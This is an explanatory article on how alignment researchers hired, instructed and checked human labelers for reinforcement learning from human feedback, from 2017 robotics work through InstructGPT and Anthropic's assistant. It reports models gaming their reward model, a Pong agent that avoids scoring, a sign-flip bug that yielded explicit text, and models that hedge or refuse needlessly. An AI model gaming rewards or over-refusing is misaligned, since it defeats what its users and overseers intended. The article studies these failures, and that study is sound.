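# Managing Human Labelers in AI Alignment Research

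## Why alignment researchers began hiring people to judge model outputs

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of its practical work depends on labelers, people paid to compare, rate or write text. A method called reinforcement learning from human feedback turns many of their judgments, such as "this summary is better than that one", into a training signal for a language model. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method on games and simulated robots in 2017, and OpenAI applied it to text in 2019. By 2022, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research were also paying people to judge or test their models. All of these groups ran into problems that were more about management than computer science, such as whom to hire and how to judge the quality of their work.

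### Goals that nobody could write as a formula

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase its reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. In an Atari game, the reward can be the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts from tasks that have no score, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to write a formula that computes the reward from the robot's sensors, and if a simple formula only roughly fits the goal, the robot often learns to increase the reward without doing what anyone wanted.

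In one older approach, a person demonstrates a task for the system to imitate, but few people could demonstrate how to move a robot that has many joints and a body unlike their own. In another, a person grades everything the system does, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and grading all of it would cost too much. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of the system's behavior and trained a second model to predict their judgments. The second model's predictions served as the reward for everything else.

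In the experiments, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. They could also answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which the researchers discarded. The instructions for each task were a sentence or two long. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, contractors were told to favor the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. Before judging clips of an Atari game, contractors played it for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and between half an hour and five hours per task.

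With 700 answers per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. The system improved on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips were hard to follow. The most striking result was a backflip, a behavior nobody had a formula for. For this task, the researchers made the 900 comparisons themselves, in less than an hour. Labor was cheap, as the team estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for computing.

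Small signs of the later difficulties had already appeared. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor did not follow the usual labeling schedule. When human answers trained the system less effectively than error-free computer-generated ones, the researchers suspected mistakes, differing standards among contractors, and uneven working hours.

### From video clips to language

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They argued that people express complicated values mostly in words, so a system must work with language to learn them. They also had in mind proposals in which an AI system must explain itself to the person supervising it.

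Debate is the best known of these. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way to align systems stronger than humans, in which two AI systems argue for opposing positions and a human judge decides between them. The method depends on how well its judges decide, and they wrote that it would take significant research to know whether it worked with real ones. They wanted to test it in natural language "as soon as possible", which required both people to give verdicts and language models that could learn from them. Human judges still matter. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reported that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, and cast doubt on its benefits when a weaker AI model does the judging.

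### How comparisons train a language model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is the clearest example of the procedure that became standard. In this work, OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers started with a language model already trained on a large body of text, then trained it on summaries the posters had written so that its own attempts would be worth comparing.

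For each post, they then sampled summaries from several versions of the model and from the original poster, and sent them to labelers in pairs. A labeler read the post and said which summary was better. Researchers preferred these comparisons to numerical grades because, as both Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues had found, people have trouble giving consistent absolute scores. The 2019 team had asked labelers to pick the best of four texts instead of two, so that each reading of the source covered more options.

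The comparisons went into a reward model (Anthropic's papers call it a "preference model"). This is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score of a given summary for a given post. Training adjusts the scores to make the following quantity, averaged over all comparisons, as small as possible:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the post, y₁ is the summary the labeler preferred, y₂ is the one the labeler rejected, and r is the score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that the labeler prefers y₁. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for y₁ gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Only the gap matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, so a single score has no meaning by itself. The loss is smaller when the reward model assigned a higher probability to the labeler's choice.

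The formula doesn't account for careless labelers. Suppose the reward model scores one summary three points above another and the labeler picks the lower-scored one by mistake. The loss is then about 3.0 instead of 0.05, and training pulls the scores toward the mistake. Christiano and colleagues had partly guarded against this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The predicted probability of either choice then never falls below 5%, which caps the influence of any single wrong answer.

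The next step trains the language model itself, now called the policy. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually one named PPO, for proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy to write summaries that score higher. No person needs to read these. The reward includes a penalty for straying from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

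The fraction compares the probability of summary y under the policy being trained, π, with its probability under the original model, π₀. If training has made a summary far more likely than it was, the logarithm is large and the reward drops. The constant β sets how severe this penalty is. The penalty keeps the policy from repeating the same few phrases and keeps its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

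Stiennon and colleagues tested what happens as this restraint loosens. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model and asked labelers to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with more training labelers liked them less, even though the predicted scores stayed high. Eventually, higher scores went with worse summaries, so the reward model could substitute for the labelers only within limits.

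A simpler way to use a reward model is to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score. OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser, performed best with this method, choosing from 64 attempts. The method uses more computing per answer but needs no further training of the policy.

Researchers can repeat the whole cycle, but the algorithm and the workforce had conflicting needs. In online collection, labels arrive continuously while the policy trains, so the reward model keeps up with the policy's changing output. This worked better for Christiano and colleagues. When their system learned only from early labels, it sometimes played Pong by avoiding lost points and never scoring any. Online collection also improved Ziegler and colleagues' summaries, but they had to pause training whenever labels fell behind schedule. Stiennon and colleagues switched to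 sending labelers large batches between training runs. They listed this change and much closer contact with the labelers as the two steps they took to improve data quality.

### The projects and their workforces

Over the next two years OpenAI chose tasks that were increasingly hard to judge. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) trained a model to summarize whole novels. Reading one took a labeler more than twelve hours on average, so the team split each book into passages and had the model summarize the passages, then the summaries. Labelers could judge each summary without having read the book. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) made a browsing model quote its sources so that labelers could check its claims against them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) covered many tasks instead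 of one. Its InstructGPT models learned from labelers' judgments of responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers, which ranged from story requests to summaries, and to prompts that labelers wrote.

| Project | Source of labelers | Number of labelers, where known | Labels | Who checked quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text style and summaries, 2019 (Ziegler and colleagues) | Scale AI, a labeling company | – | 5,000 choices for style and 60,000 for summaries, each among four texts | Scale AI, working from the researchers' instructions and about 100 example comparisons |
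| Reddit summaries, 2020 (Stiennon and colleagues) | Upwork, a freelancing platform; Scale AI and Lionbridge, labeling companies | At least 36, thanked by name | 64,832 comparisons | The researchers |
| Book summaries, 2021 (Wu and colleagues) | Many of the 2020 labelers, and new ones | 42, thanked by name | About 100,000 comparisons and written summaries | Often a second labeler, who gave detailed feedback; the researchers kept in frequent contact |
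| WebGPT, 2021 (Nakano and colleagues) | Upwork and Surge AI, a labeling company | 56 (10 from Upwork, 46 from Surge AI) | 21,548 comparisons and 6,209 demonstrations | The researchers, through paid trial work and agreement checks |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | Contractors whom OpenAI selected | 40 | Rankings of outputs for about 33,000 prompts; demonstrations drawn from a set of about 13,000 prompts | OpenAI, beginning with a screening test |

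Anthropic's 2022 project similarly trained a general assistant on people's comparisons of its replies. Redwood Research instead had people write passages designed to fool a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes this attempt to build a classifier that would avoid even a single catastrophic failure. The classifier was meant to detect injuries in fiction, which served as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. Some of the writers used software tools, and Redwood trained the classifier on the passages they all produced.

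The workforces in the table are small given how much the research depended on them. Five people supplied about half of the WebGPT data. Half of the 36 labelers Stiennon and colleagues thanked in 2020 were thanked again in the book project a year later, so OpenAI was by then keeping trained labelers from one project to the next. Relying on so few people limits whose preferences a model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than to human values in general.

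The work had also become slower. Judgments took a few seconds each in 2017, but later took about two minutes for a passage of a novel and ten minutes for a pair of WebGPT answers. Based on the average times Nakano and colleagues give, their data took more than 5,000 hours of labor. The $36 experiment had grown into work that required a payroll, and from 2020 on the researchers did much of the supervising they had first left to a vendor, a company that supplies labelers and often checks their work.

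Researchers had few ways to check labelers' judgments of summaries. Most of the 2017 tasks had a true score, hidden from the system but known to the researchers, so they could measure how useful the contractors' answers were. On the robotics tasks, human labels were at worst about half as efficient as perfect ones. Summaries had no such score. Ziegler and colleagues noted that their questions had no unambiguous right answer, and that even people who understood the task in the same way often disagreed, including the researchers themselves. It was also risky to have the same labelers evaluate the finished model, because a model trained on one group's judgments tends to please that group, even where the group is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues called such an evaluation "perilous". Labelers rated their summarization models highly, for example, but the models mostly copied sentences from the source.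 Without an answer key, researchers who disagreed with a labeler had to work out whether the labeler had been careless or had a point.

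## Low-effort labels and the 2019 models that copied their sources

A careless label and a considered one can look the same in the data. Suppose a labeler prefers a summary that the researchers think is worse. The labeler may have read everything but missed a swapped name, which is an honest mistake. Or the labeler may have noticed the swapped name and still preferred that summary because the other one left out the main event. This is honest disagreement, and the researchers might change their minds on hearing the reason. A low-effort label is one where the labeler took a shortcut to save time instead of doing the task, such as picking the summary whose phrases appear in the post without reading the post. The term describes how the labeler chose, so a low-effort label can still be right.

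In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025), Zhang, Pang and colleagues model this idea mathematically. On each question, a labeler could report a "high-effort signal", their best guess after careful thought, or a "cheap signal" that takes almost no effort to get. In what they call a naive strategy, the labeler makes the effort on some questions and reports the cheap signal or a random answer on the rest. Cheap signals can match across labelers more closely than careful judgments do, so agreement doesn't prove that anyone made the effort.

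Disagreement doesn't prove that someone was lazy, because people who do the work can have unstable opinions. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI responses, and researchers sometimes secretly swapped a participant's choice for the rejected response. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues place labels on a spectrum from answers with no opinion behind them to genuine preferences. When they removed the most inconsistent labelers from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A shortcut is easier to recognize from a pattern across many items, such as choices that keep following one easily checked feature. OpenAI's 2019 summarization work produced such a pattern.

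### What the labelers rewarded

Ziegler and colleagues told labelers that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the text. They listed one more fault for news articles, quotations that did not appear verbatim in the article, but did not mention copying.

The model trained on 60,000 of these labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The table combines the team's results with figures from OpenAI's 2019 post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*. Each cell gives the Reddit figure first, then the news figure.

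| Summaries | Sentences not found in the source | Judged accurate by the researchers, out of 30 | How often labelers preferred the 60,000-label model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000-label model | 29% / 2.5% | 26 / 29 | – |
| First three sentences of the source | None | – | 45% / 40% |
| Written by people | 98.9% / 96.7% | – | 96% / 84% |
| Original model, without further training | 96.3% / 91.7% | 6 / 6 | 96% / 91% |
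| Model trained to imitate human-written summaries | 96.9% / 83.6% | 8 / 19 | 97% / 80% |
| The imitating model, then trained on 60,000 labels | 94.0% / 69.6% | 11 / 20 | 80% / 74% |

Labelers liked copied summaries best. They even preferred the first three sentences of the source, which take no skill to produce, to the trained model's summaries. They preferred those three sentences to human-written summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news.

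The model copied selectively. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello" and 1.4% of news articles with a similar preamble. The original model also skipped such openings, so the researchers could not attribute this selectivity to the labels.

### Two explanations for the copying

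The researchers' first explanation was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original model sometimes copied, and those summaries were true, while the ones in its own words were usually false. Labelers who penalized false statements, as instructed, would therefore have kept choosing the copies, and training would have made copying more common. Paraphrasing accurately was hard for models at the time, and the imitating models often swapped names or merged separate statements into a false one. On this account, the labelers followed the instructions, but the researchers had left something out of them.

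However, guarding against errors does not explain why labelers rejected nearly all of the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI's second explanation was that labelers wanted to work quickly and followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it". Looking for a matching sentence takes a few seconds, while judging whether a summary covers the main points requires reading the whole article. On the Reddit task, labelers also agreed with one another somewhat more often than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the shortcut from the labelers' choices, and they wrote in the abstract only that the model "may be exploiting" it.

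A year later, Stiennon and colleagues collected evidence that weakens the case that low-effort labels explain the copying of news articles. They managed their labelers closely and paid them by the hour, so the labelers had less reason to rush. The labelers still rated the first three sentences of an article above the human-written summary, at 6.23 versus 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Much of the gap came from length, since the three sentences were about 50% longer, and adjusting for this cut their score to 5.68.

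The researchers then checked 143 of these judgments themselves. In 20 of them, the labeler had preferred the three sentences by three points or more. Of the 20 human-written summaries in those comparisons, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The summaries were "highlights" from news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The team read the labelers' explanations and found their judgments reasonable. Some of the 2019 labelers who rejected such summaries were probably following their instructions correctly, and the 2019 researchers had overestimated the quality of the summaries.

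The 2019 labelers' 97% preference for the first three sentences of a Reddit post is harder to excuse. The 2020 labelers rated simple copying poorly, often giving a post's opening sentences high marks for accuracy but low marks for covering what mattered. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the later team filtered the posts and kept only human-written summaries within a narrow range of lengths. Even so, the 2019 result is difficult to explain unless the labelers took a shortcut.

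The 2020 labelers showed no special preference for copied text. When choosing between two Reddit summaries from the same model, they picked the one with more copying 58% of the time, and the researchers did so 62% of the time. For news summaries, labelers picked it about half the time. The largest model trained on their labels also copied slightly less than the model it started from.

Better labels explain only part of this change. The 2020 models were also larger, and their training began from a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. The 2019 labels rewarded copying, but starting from an imitating model had already greatly reduced it that year. After training on 60,000 labels, that model copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news.

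### Why the labelers' own verdict could not reveal the fault

The labelers preferred the model's output to human writers' on 96% of Reddit posts. Their votes alone would have made the project look very successful. But the same workforce had trained the model, and a labeler who rewarded copying during training would reward it again in the test.

Three labelers judged each item, and the majority decided. Majority voting removes mistakes that individuals make independently, but it strengthens a habit most of them share. If 80% of labelers pick the copied summary on sight and the rest pick the other one, the copied summary wins about 90% of three-person votes.

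The researchers found the problem by including each article's first three sentences as a competitor, counting copied sentences and judging 30 articles from each dataset themselves. They had routinely labeled outputs throughout the project because they knew they would do the task honestly, but they felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing their own judgments and made an exception only for the accuracy counts in the table.

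### Bad labels that reached training first

Ziegler and colleagues blamed their failure to catch the shortcut on collecting labels online, while the model trained. The system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers and retrained the reward model 19 times on the growing set of answers. Scale AI, the vendor, typically had about 30 minutes to return a label.

That left little time to judge the labelers. Scale AI tested them with gold items, tasks whose answers it already trusted, but it needed many answers to tell a poor labeler from an honest one with different priorities. By the time it caught someone, the reward model might already have learned from their labels. Removing those labels would help the next reward model, but the policy would already have spent part of its training optimizing for the wrong scores. The team often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had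 finished.

An earlier format had been even easier to cheat. Labelers rated each text from 1 to 10, and if most honest ratings were 7 or 8, someone who always answered 7 could pass the quality checks. Ratings also drifted during training, as labelers got used to the changing quality of the samples.

The team decided to move to batched collection, which keeps the reward model fixed while the policy trains between batches. A vendor can then take days to check each batch before anyone uses it. The team also wanted simpler software, because an error in any part of the online system could ruin the whole run.

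Collecting labels in batches lost some of the advantage of online collection. Labelers preferred summaries from online training about 65% of the time over those from a model trained only on labels of the original model's outputs. On the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style, online collection made no difference. Collecting repeated batches recovers some of the lost advantage because each new round covers the policy's latest output. The comparison also could not show the benefit of slower checking, because the team had expected to need online collection and gathered all its labels on the fast schedule, even for experiments that did not require it.

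### The flipped sign and the stop cord

One failure in the 2019 project happened even though the labelers followed their instructions. The model's task was to continue stories in a positive tone, and the researchers had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. A code change then reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce what labelers liked least.

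Usually this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from the original model, and the combined effect kept the text fluent. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run was over.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggested borrowing the Andon cord from Toyota's factories, which a worker pulls to halt production when something is wrong. A similar mechanism would have let any labeler stop the training. Labelers may notice a fault before the engineers do, but only if they see the model's output while it trains, and under batched collection they see nothing until the run ends. Batching made careless labelers easier to catch, but it would also have made the cord useless in most cases.

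### Labelers who paste in a chatbot's answer

Labelers who took the shortcut in 2019 still had to glance at the text, but once chatbots were widely available, a labeler could hand over the whole task. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an open task market, to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell human-written summaries from a language model's and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reported a rate of about a third among 168 workers on Prolific, a market that caters to researchers. Nobody had told these workers to avoid chatbots, and chatbots summarize well, so the figures may not apply to other labeling work.

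Newer results differ greatly between markets. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied a question and pasted in outside text, or who pasted text for every open question. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not be certain who had used a chatbot. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or been the same person. Still, the choice of market clearly mattered more than anything else the study varied.

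Companies that train models have had the same trouble with their own contractors. According to Futurism, internal documents show that "spam", including text generated by GPT models, flooded a Scale AI program for training Google's models between March 2023 and April 2024. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had been fired for using AI in their work. Thousands of contractors assess users' prompts and chatbot responses for the company, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*, and three of them spoke to Cox. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) adds that internal rules forbid ChatGPT, Grammarly and even AI detectors. These accounts show that some contractors use AI on frontier training work,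 but not how common this is.

A company that wants a chatbot's judgment can get it directly for far less money. The harm comes when a company pays for human judgment and unknowingly trains on something else.

Researchers who collect written answers have some evidence for spotting chatbot use, but much of it is weak. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Nearly two thirds of those 44 cited an AI-like writing style, and the same number cited unusually fast work. But the suspected chatbot users in Xu and Malkin's study were, if anything, slower than the other participants, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with six. A speed check may therefore catch careless people but miss chatbot users.

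Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, but this did not produce careful answers either. At least 27.5% of the group still appeared to have used a chatbot, and 29.4% gave bare or irrelevant answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

Comparisons are harder still to police, because a choice between A and B has no writing style. Zhang and colleagues instead look for information in a labeler's choices that a chatbot could not have supplied. The researchers have a chatbot answer the same questions, then consider only those on which it gave the same answer, say A. Within that group, a labeler's score is:

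score = (agreement with a colleague on the same question) − (agreement between answers to different questions)

Suppose a careful colleague picks A on 70% of these questions. A labeler who copies the chatbot picks A every time, so they agree with the colleague 70% of the time whether or not the two sets of answers are matched by question, and they score zero. A second careful labeler also picks A 70% of the time, but does so where A is the better answer, and agrees with the colleague on 80% of the questions. If their answers were compared on mismatched questions, they would agree 58% of the time, so this labeler scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. Two people copying the same chatbot would agree with each other almost perfectly, but both would still score about zero.

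The team tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of AI responses by replacing some of the real labelers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The method ranked a real labeler above a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for older methods and 50% for chance. It worked less well when the researchers' chatbot was not the one the cheater had used, and some real labelers scored below the average cheater, so a low score alone is a weak reason to fire anyone. The method also needs at least two people to answer the same question, but Stiennon and colleagues usually bought only one label per comparison to cover as many comparisons as possible, and shared 10–20% of each labeler's questions with others.

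## Writing instructions for labelers

The 2019 instructions for judging summaries were a few lines long and did not mention copying. Gaps like this cause problems because instructions are the closest thing these projects have to a written definition of the goal. A reward model learns from labelers' choices, and labelers cannot ask the researchers about every item. "Choose the best summary" works as a definition only if labelers who have never met would apply it in much the same way, including to cases the researchers did not foresee.

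### How OpenAI drafted instructions in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. Next they hired a few labelers to do the same task, discussed the pairs on which they disagreed, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. For a second task, scoring summaries on separate scales, the researchers scored a small set to find out what confused them, wrote the instructions, and added a trial run with a few labelers before bringing in the rest. They also included a section answering the first labelers' questions.

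Arguing before drafting the instructions helps because people can agree on a word but mean different things by it. Two researchers may both want "accurate" summaries and discover only when they compare two real ones that they disagree about whether to accept a small made-up detail.

The final instructions for comparing Reddit summaries explained what Reddit is, translated its slang, and included a worked example. They listed six qualities, with more weight on those near the top:

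1. Essence: the summary represents the post well.
2. Clarity: it is easy to read and expresses ideas clearly.
3. Accuracy: its information matches the post.
4. Purpose: it serves the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice.
5. Concision: it is short and to the point.
6. Style: it is written in the style of the post.

The team told labelers that each of these was a matter of degree and that there were no firm rules for trading one off against another. Labelers would learn to make these judgments through practice and feedback, so the written instructions were only part of the definition.

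News articles needed different instructions. To avoid penalizing the human-written news summaries, which had started as bullet points, the researchers asked labelers to put less emphasis on smooth sentences. They also asked labelers to worry less about whether a summary matched the article's purpose.

Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post or compared the two summaries. Someone who knows the story fills in missing details without noticing. If a summary reads "she told him and he left", a labeler who has just read the post knows who left and why, but the summary's intended reader does not. The researchers found this step exposed ambiguities that labelers might otherwise have missed. It probably also discouraged the shortcuts labelers took in 2019, since they had to write something about each summary before choosing.

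### When accuracy and coverage conflict

For the separate scales, labelers gave each summary a score from 1 to 7 for coherence (whether it is understandable on its own), accuracy, coverage of the important information, and overall quality. The researchers described what scores of 1, 4 and 7 meant on every scale. For accuracy they also defined a 5:

| Score | Accuracy of the summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completely wrong, made up, or the opposite of the post |
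| 4 | Contains at least one substantial claim that the post does not mention or that contradicts it |
| 5 | Contains any such claim, however small |
| 7 | Contains nothing incorrect or misleading |

A summary with any invented information, however trivial, could score no higher than 5. This left the meaning of a 6 unclear, so the team had to explain it in the list of common questions.

One comparison shows why labelers disagreed even with careful definitions. A woman planning her wedding writes that she is anxious about shopping for a dress and is having trouble getting her bridesmaids together. Her mother left when she was 14, and she fears she will break down in front of her future mother-in-law and offend her. Summary A says she doubts whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B says only that she expects to become a "blubbering baby" and offend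 her mother-in-law. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

The researchers judged A inaccurate because the woman never says she has doubts about trying on dresses. They considered B entirely accurate but thought it missed the essence of the post. On the scales, A could score at most 5 for accuracy and B could score 7, but B leaves out enough to score 4 or less for coverage, so the scores don't settle which is better. The ordered list favors A because essence comes before accuracy, but the order was only a general guide, so a labeler could choose B without breaking a rule.

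The team picked this example from ten disputed comparisons to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how often such splits occur. Their broader results suggest that coverage mattered most in practice. Models with higher coverage scores tended to have higher overall scores, while every model scored well on coherence.

### Scores, comparisons and separate questions

OpenAI dropped 1-to-10 ratings in 2019, partly because they were easy to game and drifted over time, although in principle a score carries more information than a choice because it records how good each text is. The ratings also made it hard to compare labelers. Suppose one person gives three summaries 4, 6 and 9, and another gives them 6, 7 and 8. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but researchers must convert one person's scale into the other's before they can tell. Ziegler and colleagues found that this conversion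 was noisy even for good labelers. In experiments on artificial tasks, a model learned almost as much from comparisons as from scores.

Later projects recovered some of the lost information. The 2020 labelers marked their choice on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of *n* responses contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. These comparisons overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fit the training labels too closely to predict new ones well. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

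With any of these formats, a labeler may still have to weigh one fault against another, as in the wedding example. Ziegler and colleagues argued that averaging more labels would not fully solve this problem, and suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction. Two labelers who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each has named a real one, which makes their work easier to check.

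Another solution is to ask about each quality separately. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless, two aims that conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. In one of their examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A complete answer is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, but a refusal is safer. Their labelers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and called it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness.

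The researchers also had labelers judge responses from the same round by a single overall preference, and labelers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The researchers inspected 10% of the labels and approved at least 90% of those from the split format, compared with less than 80% of those from the single-preference format.

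This is direct evidence that changing the question can make labels more consistent, although it comes from one project and the gain on safety was modest. Part of the gain may have come from easier questions, since labelers no longer had to weigh helpfulness against harm. The researchers had to make that tradeoff instead, which they did by setting a limit on average harm and training the model to be as helpful as possible within it. Ordinary training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but improved its safety much less. That comparison changed the training method as well as the labels, so it does not isolate the effect of the question.

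### InstructGPT's detailed rules and changing priorities

InstructGPT's labelers judged responses to almost any request a customer might make, and OpenAI gave them long instructions and revised them throughout the project. OpenAI asked labelers to reward responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask and does not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful one corrects a false premise, so a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should not just reply that the reason is unclear.

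The researchers stopped asking labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful" because labelers had to guess too much about how someone would eventually use the text and could not answer reliably. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content, insulted a protected group, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These questions are easier to answer but cover less, so a polite, well-written fraud email could pass all three.

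For the final tests, OpenAI also told labelers to normally prefer the more truthful and harmless response over the more helpful one. They could choose a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine, law or lending. For borderline cases, OpenAI asked them which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

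During training, however, labelers had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order for the final tests because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". They had not used this order in training because it would have required them to decide when a model should refuse. When it should refuse depends on the application, and a model that learned to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. They left these decisions to later work.

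The same response could therefore score well in training and badly in the final test. If a user asked for an insulting message, training rewarded the model for writing it well. When researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than that of GPT-3, the model it was built from. This is consistent with telling labelers to put helpfulness first, but it could also have happened because the model got better at following requests in general.

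### Anthropic's open criteria

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Anthropic's crowdworkers much more freedom. The crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two responses at each turn, mostly using their own understanding of "helpful" and "harmful". The researchers wanted to test a training method and did not see it as their job to define those words.

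They also had practical reasons. They expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express in a choice but hard to write down, and detailed rules can override such intuitions. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on their money as a smaller, more closely checked dataset.

In practice the criteria were less open than this suggests. Anthropic told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and linked to expanded instructions with worked examples. In one, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs, and the assistant quotes $317 for October 8th. Anthropic called this a terrible response because the model had no access to prices or the current date. In a good response, the assistant would admit this, recommend a search engine and offer a rough estimate.

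Anthropic differed more deeply from OpenAI in who handled conflicts between the criteria. OpenAI's labelers weighed helpfulness against harm within a single choice. Anthropic collected the two kinds of judgment in separate conversations, so a crowdworker rarely had to weigh them. The conflict reappeared in training, where reward models trained only on helpfulness data predicted the harmlessness choices much worse than chance, as did models trained only on harmlessness data when predicting the helpfulness choices.

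The freedom had drawbacks. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, though the researchers had also decided not to select workers for agreement. Detailed guidance did not always help either. The expanded instructions asked crowdworkers to check factual claims and distrust web links, yet the workers often preferred responses containing links that did not work. Bai and colleagues had not expected them to do much checking. Labelers who want to get on with the task have a reason to skip instructions that take several minutes to follow, especially when they are paid per task, as most of Anthropic's crowdworkers were.

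### How wording reached the models' behavior

OpenAI's instructions asked labelers to reward answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and InstructGPT sometimes hedged needlessly. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result accurately. It listed possibilities from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labelers had rewarded cautious-sounding answers and that the reward model had learned to favor hedging in general. They did not train a second model on labels collected without the instruction to test this, and they called for more study of how instructions affect models.

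The explanation for Anthropic's over-cautious models is better documented. For the harmlessness data, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into bad behavior and then choose the *more* harmful of its two responses. Training treated the other response as the better one. The researchers chose this design so crowdworkers could push a conversation as far as it would go and discover how badly the model could behave.

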